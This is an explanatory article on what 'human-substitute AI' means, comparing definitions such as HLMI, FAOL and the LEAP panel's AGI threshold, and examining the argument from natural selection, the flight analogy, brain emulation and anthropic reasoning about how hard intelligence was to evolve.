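# Human-substitute AI: what it means, the argument from natural selection, and when experts expect it

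## What human-substitute AI means

Human-substitute AI is artificial intelligence that could do nearly all the work people do, well enough and cheaply enough that replacing them would make sense. Philosophers and computer scientists have long argued over whether engineers can build it. One argument that they can is that natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight, so deliberate engineering should eventually match it. Some critics reply that however unlikely intelligence was to evolve, people would necessarily find themselves on a planet where it had, so the human case is poor evidence of how hard intelligence is to produce. Others doubt that engineers can repeat or shorten the route evolution took. Researchers have also asked AI specialists and experienced forecasters when such systems will arrive. Their answers differ by decades, partly because the questions describe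 different kinds of AI.

"Human-substitute AI" is a descriptive label for what is usually called "human-level AI" or "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). Writers use those terms loosely, as the EA Forum's entry *Artificial intelligence* warns. The label is closest to a phrase from Carl Shulman and Stuart Armstrong (2011), who wrote of programs "capable of substituting for human performance in almost every field", including AI research. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that a colleague, Shane Legg, suggested "AGI" around 2002 as a book title. Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, had already used the term in 1997.

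Testing whether a machine can substitute for humans doesn't require a theory of intelligence. Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, wanted to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation, with an "employment test". According to MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013), he first required programs to perform the jobs people ordinarily hold, then settled for the capability to automate those jobs, since many of them will vanish anyway, as making buggy whips did. One could run the test by writing a vocational exam for every important job. MIRI concedes that probably no single human could pass them all, so a machine that did would already exceed any one person.

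### The working definitions

In the lecture slides *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman describes AI as systems that can learn almost any task humans can, whether scientific, economic or military, and calls them "robust substitutes for human labor". Because the definition is based on the ability to learn, a machine that doesn't know a trade at first still counts if it can learn it as a new recruit would.

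In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) limit the target to thinking. They mean systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest".

Gubrud approached the subject through military security. His *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997) defines advanced AGI as systems that are at least as complex and fast as the human brain, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. His examples include managing a mine, flying an aircraft and planning a battle. He feared a war machine that could run without people, who get tired and sometimes refuse orders.

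OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, defined AGI in its 2018 charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the largest survey of AI researchers, run by the research group AI Impacts, gives two further definitions. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents had to disregard tasks where being human is itself the qualification, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". Other respondents were asked about full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which "machines could be built" to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

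The most exact and most recent definition comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly polls AI experts and superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts). For the April and May 2026 round, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation. The system's inference cost, the cost of running it once trained, must also be no more than five times the cost of equivalent human labour.

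### Where the definitions part

The definitions differ most on physical work. HLMI covers "every task", so it includes roofing and nursing. The LEAP panel excludes physical work, as does the evaluation group METR, whose briefing *AGI* reserves the term for AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at expert level, including months-long projects. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), the Google DeepMind researchers who proposed "levels of AGI", a scale of performance grades, held that physical abilities make a system more general but are not a precondition. OpenAI's definition does not mention physical work. AI could meet a definition limited to desk work while whole sectors of the economy still need people to do physical work.

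*Pathways to AGI* (2026) points out that "outperform humans" could mean outperforming the best person at a task, a randomly chosen person or an average over humanity. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" has no fixed reference point because people differ so much in schooling, culture and access to tools. This is a fair objection to "human-level" as a theoretical property, but a weaker one to a practical test, which can specify the comparison. The LEAP panel specifies one and ties it to 2025, so the standard does not rise as professionals work with better AI.

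Tasks and occupations are also different units. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, and a person may still be needed for the few that a machine cannot do. A system could meet the LEAP threshold in accountancy and still be unable to do a tenth of an accountant's non-physical tasks. HLMI and FAOL allow no such gap, because HLMI covers every task and FAOL covers every occupation. The two are nearly equivalent by definition, since machines that can do every task can do every job, but survey respondents expect FAOL much later.

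AI Impacts (2014) distinguishes AI that can do what a person does, whatever the price, from AI that can do it as cheaply as the person. A system that cost ten billion dollars a year to run might be alarming, and it might transform a weapons programme, but it would not displace office staff. HLMI and FAOL require machines to be cheaper than workers. The LEAP ceiling of five times the human cost is looser. Few employers would switch at that price, so the ceiling is better read as a test of whether the ability exists at a price of the same order as wages. Shulman, Gubrud and OpenAI set no price, though the word "substitute" suggests that someone could afford to use the AI in place of labour.

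The last choice, between technical feasibility and actual adoption, causes the most confusion. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) separate three stages: a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it; it is then built into products and workflows; and only later does it affect productivity or employment. The gaps can be long. Electrification took two to four decades to raise productivity across American manufacturing, though software spreads faster. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 can therefore both be right. Sarma and colleagues themselves mistakenly describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment, whereas the survey asked only whether the machines "could be built". The LEAP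 definition falls between feasibility and adoption, because it requires a system to be on sale but doesn't require anyone to have bought it.

How widely AI will be adopted is also hard to predict from its abilities. The computer scientist Ernest Davis observes that a new technology often changes a whole process instead of doing what the workers did. A machine may therefore eliminate jobs without being as capable as the people who held them. Jobs may also remain even when a machine matches workers on every test.

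These considerations favour a definition that requires AI to do "nearly all the work" rather than "every task", and to do it "well enough to replace" humans rather than "better". AI Impacts gives two examples. If a few diners insist on human waiters, little of importance changes, so requiring AI to take every job sets the bar too high. And if machines took over all hairdressing by offering slightly worse but far cheaper haircuts, hairdressers would be out of work even though no machine cut hair as well as they did.

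### Why "human-level" misleads

Software does not draw level with people at every skill at once, although the phrase suggests a machine that does. In 1958 Allen Newell and colleagues wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour, but the machines that eventually beat every human player could do almost nothing else. Shulman and Bostrom think uniformly human-level performance is unlikely, except perhaps in a close emulation of a human brain, because programs are already superhuman in many fields. By the time a system is adequate at its weakest skill, it will therefore be far better than people at its strongest ones, and AI Impacts writes that the first "human-level" machine may look "very super-human".

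*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) measures AI against the cognitive abilities of a well-educated adult. It distinguishes "human-level AI", which would match those abilities, from "economy-level AI", which would need the specialised know-how of many trades. It divides cognition into ten domains and adapts psychological tests to each. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57% overall, with strong results in domains that depend on knowledge and severe deficits in long-term memory. The overall score is a poor guide to whether an AI could replace a worker, because a person who could not remember last week would be hard to employ whatever their other skills.

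None of these definitions requires consciousness. Gubrud said explicitly that his systems need not be "conscious" or have any ability that their application does not require. The DeepMind researchers likewise chose to judge systems by what they can do rather than how they do it, as Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* reports. A machine's ability to do the accounts does not depend on whether it has experiences, though whether it has them may matter a great deal morally.

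### One system, seven verdicts

The definitions measure different things, so a machine can meet one without meeting another. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, tested the claim that generative AI was already AGI because it outperformed a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, only definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Definitions based on economic substitution left the question open because there was not enough evidence that the systems could replace workers.

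To see the differences, suppose a company sells a system that works on its own and performs 95% of all desk tasks at the level of a leading expert. It costs three times as much as the person it would replace, and it has no body.

| Definition | Work covered | Cost limit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman | Almost any task humans can do | None stated | Doubtful |
| Shulman and Bostrom | Virtually all cognitive domains of interest | None | Passes |
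| Gubrud | Industrial and military work that needs a human mind | None | Probably passes |
| OpenAI | Most economically valuable work | None | Depends on "most" |
| HLMI | Every task | Cheaper than people | Fails |
| FAOL | Every occupation | Cheaper than people | Fails |
| LEAP panel | 90% of non-physical tasks in each desk occupation | Five times human cost | Passes, with a condition |

The system does not meet the definition of HLMI because it cannot do 5% of desk tasks, cannot do physical work, and costs too much. Any one of these would exclude it. It does not meet the definition of FAOL either, unless engineers could already build cheaper versions with bodies, since that definition depends on what they could build rather than what is on the market. Under OpenAI's wording, the answer depends on what share of economically valuable work is done at a desk and whether "most" means 51% or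 90%, an ambiguity that Sarma and colleagues also note. Gubrud's test is about brains, and a computer can send commands to an aircraft without having hands, but skill at desk tasks does not prove skill at flying. Shulman's "labor" presumably includes manual work, which would exclude the system, though a reader who took him to mean skilled mental work would include it.

The LEAP panel's threshold applies to each occupation separately. A system that averages 95% over all desk work would still fail if it managed only 70% in one occupation.

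The system is not a human substitute in the full sense. At that price, most employers would keep their desk staff. A steep fall in running costs would remove that obstacle, but the system still would not replace builders or nurses.

### Natural selection and what "blind" means

The argument from evolution relies on some basic biology. Individuals in a population vary. New variation comes from mutations, which are changes in DNA such as copying errors, and in sexual species also from the reshuffling of genes in each generation. Offspring inherit many of their parents' traits because they receive copies of their parents' genes. Selection occurs when some of the differences between individuals affect how many surviving offspring they leave. When variation, inheritance and selection occur together, traits that help their carriers reproduce tend to become more common.

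Natural selection can spread even a small advantage through a population. Suppose carriers of a new variant leave 1% more surviving offspring than everyone else. In the simplest model, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers then grows by a factor of 1.01 each generation. If one individual in a thousand carries the variant at first, the ratio starts at 1 to 999, and carriers make up half the population once 1.01^*t* reaches 999, at about *t* = 694 generations. At 20 years per generation, that takes about 14,000 years. Growth is less steady in real populations, and chance eliminates many useful mutations while they are still rare. But each change that does spread becomes the starting point for the next, and over hundreds of millions of years such changes can accumulate into an eye or a brain.

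Biologists and philosophers call this process blind because it involves no foresight. Mutations arise without regard to what the organism needs. Selection depends on reproduction now, so a change that would help only in combination with ten later ones isn't favored for that future benefit. A lineage can therefore get stuck at a local optimum, a design that no small change improves even though a very different design would be much better. Although mutations arise by chance, the process as a whole isn't random, because which mutations spread depends heavily on their effects.

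Shulman and Bostrom stress that natural selection does not favour intelligence for its own sake. A better brain can use more energy and delay maturity, and animals that die young have little time to benefit from learning. Greater intelligence spread only where, on balance, it helped animals leave more offspring. Engineers can pursue intelligence directly, and Shulman credits them with theory, planning and foresight, though they have less time and fewer resources than evolution had.

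## The case that engineers can match what evolution produced

The comparison between engineers and natural selection is nearly as old as the computer. Turing (1950) estimated that sixty programmers, working at his own pace, would need about fifty years to write an adult mind by hand, even if they discarded nothing. He proposed writing a program for a child's mind instead and educating it. The first attempt would not be right, so the experimenter would teach one version, see how well it learned, alter it and try again.

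Turing compared the structure of the child machine to hereditary material, changes to the machine to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. He hoped the process would be "more expeditious than evolution", because survival is a slow way to find out which design is better and an intelligent experimenter can find out sooner. The experimenter also doesn't have to wait for random mutations, and after tracing the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would fix it. Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views. His plan also relied on a guess that a newborn's brain contains "rather little mechanism". If the brain instead contains a lot of inherited structure, most of the work would be in writing the child program.

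Turing compared two methods without arguing that the success of one guaranteed the success of the other. The roboticist Hans Moravec made that argument in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976). He pointed out that evolution had produced several kinds of intelligent animal with limited time and materials, and concluded that people could have "great confidence" of doing the same "in short order".

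Moravec argued in part that any search, blind or not, can reach something as complicated as a brain by building it in stages. The number of ways to combine components grows exponentially with the number of components. If a device has twelve parts and each comes in ten varieties, testing every combination would take 10^12 trials. Perfecting four subassemblies of three parts each would take only 4 × 10^3 trials, and even if fitting them together took another 10^4, the total would be 14,000. This method will produce a device, though probably one less efficient than the best possible design. Moravec observed that evolution also built in stages, from amino acids to proteins, cells and organs, and that technology can use the same shortcut.

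Shane Legg, whom Goertzel credits with suggesting the term "AGI", argued in 2008 that people could repeat the progress relevant to AI much faster than evolution made it and with far less computation. According to Shulman and Bostrom, he reasoned that the insights AI needs lie in the structure of nervous systems, which are less than a billion years old. Legg accepted that people were far from being able to match everything evolution did.

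### Chalmers's two premises

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, a philosopher's study of what might follow once machines surpass human intelligence, reduced the evolutionary argument to two premises:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, people can produce AI before long.

Chalmers concluded that there will be AI before long, "absent defeaters". He used "AI" to mean a system at least as intelligent as an average person, and "before long" to mean within centuries. A defeater is anything that stops people from using an ability they have, such as a nuclear war, a loss of interest or a deliberate ban.

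The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Chalmers defended it by arguing that evolution needed no prior intelligence or forethought, so people, who have both, should in principle be much faster. He noted that someone could object that evolution had help from a superior intelligence, followed a history too complex to duplicate, or needed an enormous amount of luck. To deal with these objections, he added the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises, since it's much easier to believe that people can match evolution if it worked without miracles.

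Chalmers's revised first premise is harder to defend because it includes the claim that human intelligence evolved without extraordinary luck. Biologists have established that human intelligence evolved, but not that it did so without such luck. Chalmers recognised that anyone who thinks it did require such luck will deny the first premise instead of the second.

### Two versions of the argument

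Shulman and Bostrom kept the historical fact apart from the claim about luck. They also noticed that the argument can take two forms, depending on whether engineers are supposed to copy evolution's method. The more general form, the argument from problem difficulty, runs as follows:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human intelligence, doing so was "non-hard" for evolutionary processes. This is the evolvability premise.
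3. If it was non-hard for evolution, human-level machine intelligence is not extremely difficult for engineers. This is the transfer premise.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably achieve it before too long.

It follows that engineers will produce human-level machine intelligence before long. "Non-hard" means, roughly, that small improvements lead from primitive nervous systems to human-level brains, so a planet with life doesn't need extraordinary luck to produce such brains, though the process need not be quick or easy. The underlying claim is that a search through the whole range of possible algorithms can, without too much difficulty, find one that yields human-level intelligence on practical hardware.

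The other form, the argument from evolutionary algorithms, relies on a specific method, the genetic algorithm. This is a program that repeatedly scores a population of candidate designs and copies the best with random changes. This version of the argument keeps the historical fact and the evolvability premise but replaces the last two steps with the compute premise, which is that computers will before long be fast enough to carry out, on a human timescale, as much selection as the relevant part of evolution did. The conclusion is that people will then be able to evolve human-level intelligence inside a computer.

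This second version is easier to check because it involves a specific method, and researchers can estimate how much computing that method would take. Shulman and Bostrom concluded in 2012 that a straightforward rerun of evolution was severely out of reach, so the compute premise depends on how much computing a more efficient search could save. Without a good estimate of those savings, they wrote, one has to rely on the argument from problem difficulty. That argument is harder to refute, largely because it includes so little detail about what engineers would do.

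Both versions depend on the evolvability premise. If human intelligence was a fluke, a faithful simulation of Earth's history would nearly always fail to produce it, and engineers would have to simulate vast numbers of planets to succeed once. This premise is also the most open to challenge, because anyone able to consider the question would find that their species had evolved intelligence, however unlikely that was.

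Doubts about the separate steps add up, too. Suppose someone is 80% confident of the evolvability premise, 80% confident of the transfer premise if the first holds, and 80% confident of the timing premise if both hold. The probability that all three hold is then 0.8^3, or about 51%. The conclusion could still be more likely than that, since engineers might succeed even if intelligence was very hard to evolve.

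### Possible, feasible and soon

People who cite evolution in favour of AI may be arguing for any of three conclusions, and the weakest needs much less support than the strongest.

The weakest claim is that human-level AI is possible at all. This follows if evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical means and a built system can do whatever an evolved one can. It holds even if human intelligence arose by luck and only once in the universe. Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) note in *The Wisdom of Nature* that the brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass and uses about 20% of its energy. Human-level thought is therefore physically possible on a small power supply, which matters if AI is to be cheap enough to replace labour. This doesn't show that engineers know how to build anything so efficient.

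A stronger conclusion is that human engineers could match what evolution produced. This requires the evolvability premise and either the transfer premise or the compute premise. Even if a mechanical process produced human intelligence, it may have depended on so much luck, or so long a search, that no human project could equal it.

The strongest conclusion is that engineers will build human-level AI before long. The argument from problem difficulty needs a further premise to reach it, that engineers soon solve problems that aren't extremely difficult for them. The argument from evolutionary algorithms already has a date in its premise about compute, but its conclusion is only that people will be able to evolve human-level AI. To conclude that they will, one has to add that they'll want to and that nothing will stop them.

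Evolution's success does not show when engineers will match it, and the timing matters a good deal in practice. Shulman treats the probability of AI by 2040, by 2100 and by 3000 as separate questions, and regards the last as mostly of theoretical interest. In 1976, Moravec thought computers could match the processing power of nervous systems within a decade. Chalmers, who accepted much the same argument, wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, though he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half. He thought the main obstacle was finding the right algorithms, and warned that pioneers of successive AI methods had made optimistic predictions that failed.

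### Why engineers might do better than selection

Shulman and Bostrom describe several advantages that engineers have over natural selection, which would make the transfer premise easier to believe. The most important is that engineers can select for intelligence directly, whereas much of natural selection acts on unrelated traits, such as immune defences against constantly evolving parasites. Engineers can score candidates on mental tasks alone, and can order those tasks gradually from easy to hard so that each small gain raises the score. Legg also favoured this approach.

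Engineers can skip some problems that life had to solve first. A large part of all the selection on Earth may have gone into evolving the molecules that supply cells with energy. Engineers don't have to reinvent those molecules, because computers run on mains electricity. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a memo from the computer files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, similarly suggests that evolution spent most of its two billion years at the lower levels, perhaps before sex appeared.

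Engineers can also escape from a local optimum. Bostrom and Sandberg give the human appendix as an example. People might be better off without one, but a smaller appendix is more prone to dangerous infection, so selection can't remove it gradually. A surgeon can remove it in one operation. An engineer can start with the goal and work backwards to the changes it requires, even if the intermediate stages would be useless on their own.

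Engineers can reuse good designs from other projects, even when distant species can't share theirs. Moravec pointed out that the octopus eye evolved separately from the vertebrate eye and has no blind spot, because its optic nerve joins the back of the retina. No mammal can inherit that arrangement, but a design team can copy a competitor's best component within a week. The team can also keep a record of what failed, while natural selection keeps none and the same lethal mutations recur.

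Finally, engineers can use designs that would have killed an animal. A newborn's brain accounts for about 60% of its metabolism, according to Bostrom and Sandberg, and the birth canal limits the size of its head. A computer can fill a building and draw as much power as its owners will pay for. It can also spend years in training without being exposed to predators.

Bostrom and Sandberg offer a more general way to judge when people can improve on nature. Writing about human enhancement, they ask of any proposed improvement why people have not already evolved to have it. (A later version of the chapter, *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* by Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), is named after this question.) They accept three kinds of answer. Conditions may have changed, so a compromise that suited the savannah no longer makes sense now that food is plentiful. People may want something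 other than reproductive success. Or evolution may have been unable to produce the improvement, because it was stuck with a poor design, had too little time or could not make the material. Living cells build with proteins in water, for example, so they were never likely to evolve high-performance silicon chips.

All three answers fit AI to some extent. Electricity is abundant, employers want useful work rather than offspring, and engineers have silicon. But Bostrom and Sandberg's first two answers are reassuring mainly because someone enhancing a human starts with a working body. They compare the task to fitting a car with new wheels. Writing an AI from scratch is more like designing the car, which is far harder. The third answer, that people have tools evolution lacked, applies to AI more directly, but it is the one Bostrom and Sandberg advise using with caution, because evolution has often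 achieved with primitive means what people cannot do with their best technology.

This is why Shulman and Bostrom warn that the transfer premise can assume what the argument is supposed to show. Someone may believe the premise because they are optimistic about AI researchers, but that optimism needs evidence from somewhere other than evolution. If they think researchers can solve even problems that were extremely hard for natural selection, they will expect researchers to succeed however hard intelligence was to evolve, and the argument no longer needs evolution. The evolutionary record matters most to someone who trusts engineers to solve any problem that a blind search could solve, but not much harder ones. Learning that intelligence was not hard to evolve would give that person a reason to expect engineers to build it.

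### The comparison with flight

Moravec's best-known support for the argument is the history of the aeroplane. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people achieved it. In his account, the main obstacle was that engines produced too little power for their weight. Early steam-powered aircraft struggled, but he wrote that with enough power "a shingle will fly". Designers refined the wings once they had crude aeroplanes to learn from, and within a few decades aircraft had far surpassed birds. He believed that processing power would play the same part in AI.

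Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* checked this history against data on early engines. The engines' power-to-weight ratio rose over the years, and powered flight arrived at about the time it reached that of bird muscle. Engine progress may therefore explain why powered flight came in that decade, though the Wright brothers' experiments may explain why they flew first.

The comparison is most useful as a reply to people who think AI must be far off because the brain is intricate and poorly understood. Before the Wrights, few people understood how buzzards could glide for miles without moving their wings. Aeroplanes turned out not to need that skill, flapping wings or anything like a bird's energy efficiency. The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that the brain would look just as intricate even if a simple network ten times its size could do the same work, because animals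 could not feed or give birth to a brain that large. A sceptic therefore has to show not only that the brain does something AI can't, but also that AI needs that ability and that engineers won't soon find a way to supply it.

The comparison is a much weaker guide to when AI will arrive. Flight is a single case, and people remember it because it succeeded. The Center on Long-Term Risk itself calls it weak evidence and would like to know whether flight was typical of attempts to build what nature had already evolved. The engine data are also incomplete, and many of the steam engine figures use the weight of an entire locomotive.

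The decisive quantity is also much easier to identify after the event. Moravec thought that in AI it was processing power. The *Comments* on his paper express doubt that the ideas of 1976 would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the computing power then available, which was a thousand times more than Moravec thought necessary. They also suggest that the computers of the day might be sufficient if someone knew how to program them. If so, AI in 1976 was short of ideas, and growth in processing power would have been a poor way to predict when human-level AI would arrive.

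The two goals also differ in breadth. An aeroplane only has to fly, and doesn't need to perch on a branch, find its own food or raise young. Human-substitute AI has to do nearly all the work people do, so a program that outplays every human at chess is a closer counterpart to the aeroplane. The history of flight suggests that engineers can match nature at a particular function without copying how nature does it, but leaves open whether they can do so for thousands of functions in one affordable system. This objection has limits, though, because employers want the work done and don't care whether the machine resembles a brain.

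### Copying the brain instead

Chalmers gives a companion argument that makes no claim about how hard intelligence was to evolve. It concerns brain emulation, which means simulating the brain's internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. The argument has three premises:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, people will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
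3. If people emulate it, there will be AI.

The conclusion is again that, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long. A "machine" here is any complex system whose parts interact according to laws, and Chalmers sees no more reason to exclude the brain than to exclude the heart or the liver. He supports the second premise by arguing that people can in principle simulate physical processes as closely as they like, and that neuroscience and simulation keep improving.

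Philosophers have attacked each step. J. R. Lucas used Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof, to argue that humans are more sophisticated than any machine. Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose denied that any computer could emulate human thought. Chalmers replies that the artificial system doesn't have to be an ordinary computer. If the brain uses unusual quantum processes, as Penrose believes, engineers could build a device that uses them too. John Searle and Ned Block objected that an emulation might behave like a person without having a mind. Chalmers avoids this objection by measuring intelligence only by behaviour, which is also all that matters for replacing human labour. He takes most seriously the objection that something non-physical affects what the brain does. He finds little evidence for it but doesn't regard the matter as settled.

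The emulation argument does not need the evolvability premise because engineers would be copying a finished design instead of searching for one. Even if human brains arose by a fluke that happened only once in the universe's history, engineers now have billions of them to study. Unlike an aeroplane, an emulation would also have a broad range of abilities. A good copy of an accountant's brain could do the accounts and could presumably retrain for another desk job.

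The argument instead needs a great deal of neuroscience. Being able to simulate any physical process in principle doesn't help if nobody can scan a brain in enough detail or afford to run the resulting simulation. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, predicted human-level AI by 2030, based on when he expected whole-brain emulation to become possible. Chalmers's impression was that most neuroscientists thought such estimates were too optimistic.

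## The case that our own existence proves little

The obvious evidence for the evolvability premise is that evolution produced human-level intelligence. Critics object that people would have this evidence however hard such intelligence is to evolve, because every civilisation finds that evolution succeeded on its own planet, even if it failed almost everywhere else.

Statisticians met the same problem during the Second World War, when analysts counted the bullet holes in returning aircraft to decide where to add armour. Abraham Wald advised them to reinforce the places without holes, because planes hit there had not come back. Sandberg uses this story in *Observer selection effects* to introduce the observation selection effect, which occurs when a property of something is correlated with there being an observer to notice it. Human evolution may have required an unusually stable star, a helpful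 moon and a long series of improbable biological steps. If so, Sandberg points out, every intelligent species would find the same kind of luck in its past.

Shulman compares intelligence with sonar, which some animals use to find their way. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, people would expect to find none on Earth, so its presence is good evidence that it is not extremely hard to evolve. The presence of intelligence is not evidence in the same way, because a planet without intelligence would have nobody on it to notice that it was missing.

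### Two hypotheses and one observation

Shulman and Bostrom make the objection more precise by contrasting two hypotheses. Under Non-hard Intelligence, the evolvability premise is true, and most planets with life also develop human-level intelligence. Under Hard Intelligence, workable algorithms for intelligence are rare and no smooth path leads to them. Evolution then needs extraordinary luck to produce human-level intelligence, and does so on only 1 in 10^1000 planets with life.

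Bayes' rule shows how much an observation should change someone's confidence in the two hypotheses. The odds after the observation equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. Suppose someone starts with even odds, picks a planet with life at random, and finds human-level intelligence there. The probability of that result is more than one half under Non-hard Intelligence and 10^-1000 under Hard Intelligence, so they should become almost certain that Hard Intelligence is false.

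But people study Earth because they live on it, not because they picked it at random from the planets with life. If the observation is instead that a civilisation finds that intelligence evolved on its own planet, that observation has probability 1 under both hypotheses. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the odds stay even.

This leaves out the possibility that no civilisation exists anywhere. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) calculates how much that matters. If the universe has *N* suitable sites and observers arise at each with probability *p*, the probability that any arise at all is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. This is close to 1 when *p* is much larger than 1/*N*, and falls to roughly *Np* when *p* is much smaller. Our existence is therefore evidence only against values of *p* below about 1/*N*.

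If the odds of intelligence evolving on a suitable planet were literally 1 in 10^1000, it would almost certainly not arise anywhere in a universe the size of the part astronomers can observe, which contains far fewer than 10^100 atoms. But intelligence could be much less rare than that and still be very rare. With 10^20 suitable planets and odds of 1 in 10^15 on each, about 100,000 civilisations would arise. Evolution would have failed to produce intelligence on nearly every planet, yet the members of each civilisation could infer almost nothing about those odds from their own existence.

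The universe may also be much larger than the part we can see. Bostrom and Ćirković (2003), in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, wrote that most cosmologists probably think it is infinite, in which case civilisations would arise somewhere even if Hard Intelligence were true. If someone gives a 10% chance to a universe large enough for that, the existence of observers favours Non-hard Intelligence by about ten to one, which is useful evidence but far weaker than a factor of 10^1000.

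Some philosophers would reject even this. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) describes a dispute between those who treat the existence of life as evidence and those who take it for granted before comparing hypotheses. On the second view, a theory is no less credible for implying that life would probably never arise. That seems too lenient because, as Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell (2022) point out in *Multiple Universes and Self-Locating Evidence*, a person is surely less likely to observe anything if there are no observers.

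### God's Coin Toss

To decide how much our existence proves, we need a rule for reasoning from the fact that we are particular observers, and philosophers have two leading candidates. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class, the group of observers you might have turned out to be. The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) adds that, other things equal, your existence favours hypotheses on which many observers exist. Shulman and Bostrom use "SIA" for the two principles combined, and it has that meaning below.

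They explain the difference with a thought experiment called God's Coin Toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails. Each person is alone in a numbered room. You know all this, then discover you are in one of rooms 1 to 10. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

With SSA, you start at even odds because the number of people makes no difference by itself. You then learn that you are in one of rooms 1 to 10. Everyone is in those rooms if the coin landed heads, but only ten people in a thousand are if it landed tails. Your discovery is therefore 100 times as likely on heads, so the probability of heads rises to 100/101, or about 99%.

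With SIA, you multiply the probability of each outcome by the number of people who would be in your situation. Before you know your room number, that number is ten on heads and a thousand on tails, so tails is 100 times as likely. Once you know you are in one of rooms 1 to 10, only the ten people in those rooms share your evidence on either outcome, so the odds return to even.

| Rule | Probability of heads before you learn your room | Probability of heads after you learn it is one of rooms 1 to 10 |
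|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| SIA | 1/101 | 1/2 |

Shulman gives an example that makes SIA easier to accept. A radio show tosses a coin and calls one random number from the phone directory if it lands heads, or a hundred if it lands tails. If your phone rings, you should strongly suspect tails, because a hundred calls are much more likely to reach you than one. SIA treats existing like getting the call. Critics doubt the comparison because a person who gets no call can notice that, but a person who never exists can't.

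### What SIA implies about intelligence

Under Non-hard Intelligence, about 10^1000 times as many planets produce observers like us as under Hard Intelligence. According to SIA, someone who began with even odds should therefore end up thinking Non-hard Intelligence 10^1000 times as likely. Ordinary evidence could hardly change that conclusion. Shulman and Bostrom note that even if biologists found Hard Intelligence to be a trillion trillion times as probable as Non-hard Intelligence, a believer in SIA should still happily bet ten billion dollars against a cent that Hard Intelligence was false.

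The rule counts only observers whose evidence matches ours, so it does not always favour easier evolution. Humanity appeared about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed. If intelligence evolved quickly and reliably, most civilisations would arise early in the life of their planets, and fewer would arise as late as ours did. This points to an intermediate difficulty, at which intelligence typically takes several billion years and appears on many, but not all, planets with life.

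The apparent emptiness of the galaxy is another complication. If civilisations were common, one might have settled the Earth before humans evolved, or at least made itself visible. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) describes the same conflict between SIA, which leads one to expect a crowded universe, and searches that have found no sign of other civilisations. Something must keep visible civilisations rare, and the economist Robin Hanson called it the Great Filter. It could come early, if intelligence hardly ever evolves, or late, if civilisations nearly always destroy themselves or can't travel between stars. SIA favours a late filter, because it allows many more species to reach our stage. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that even a 0.1% initial credence in late-filter explanations would be enough for them to displace the idea that intelligence is rare.

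That preserves the evolvability premise, but it may also be evidence against very powerful AI. Katja Grace has argued that advanced AI would probably help a civilisation overcome the obstacles to interstellar travel. If SIA leads us to think that civilisations like ours are common but never spread, it should also make us less confident that anyone builds AI capable of spreading. Shulman and Bostrom reply that the size of this effect depends on what else might explain why we see no sign of other civilisations, and that the possibility that we live in a simulation arguably makes it irrelevant.

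This refers to the simulation argument, which Bostrom published in 2003. If simulated brains can be conscious, advanced civilisations might run so many simulations that simulated people with our experiences greatly outnumber unsimulated ones. One can accept this reasoning without SIA and still doubt that such simulations exist. Adding SIA raises even a small initial credence in them to near-certainty, because their existence would imply so many observers like us.

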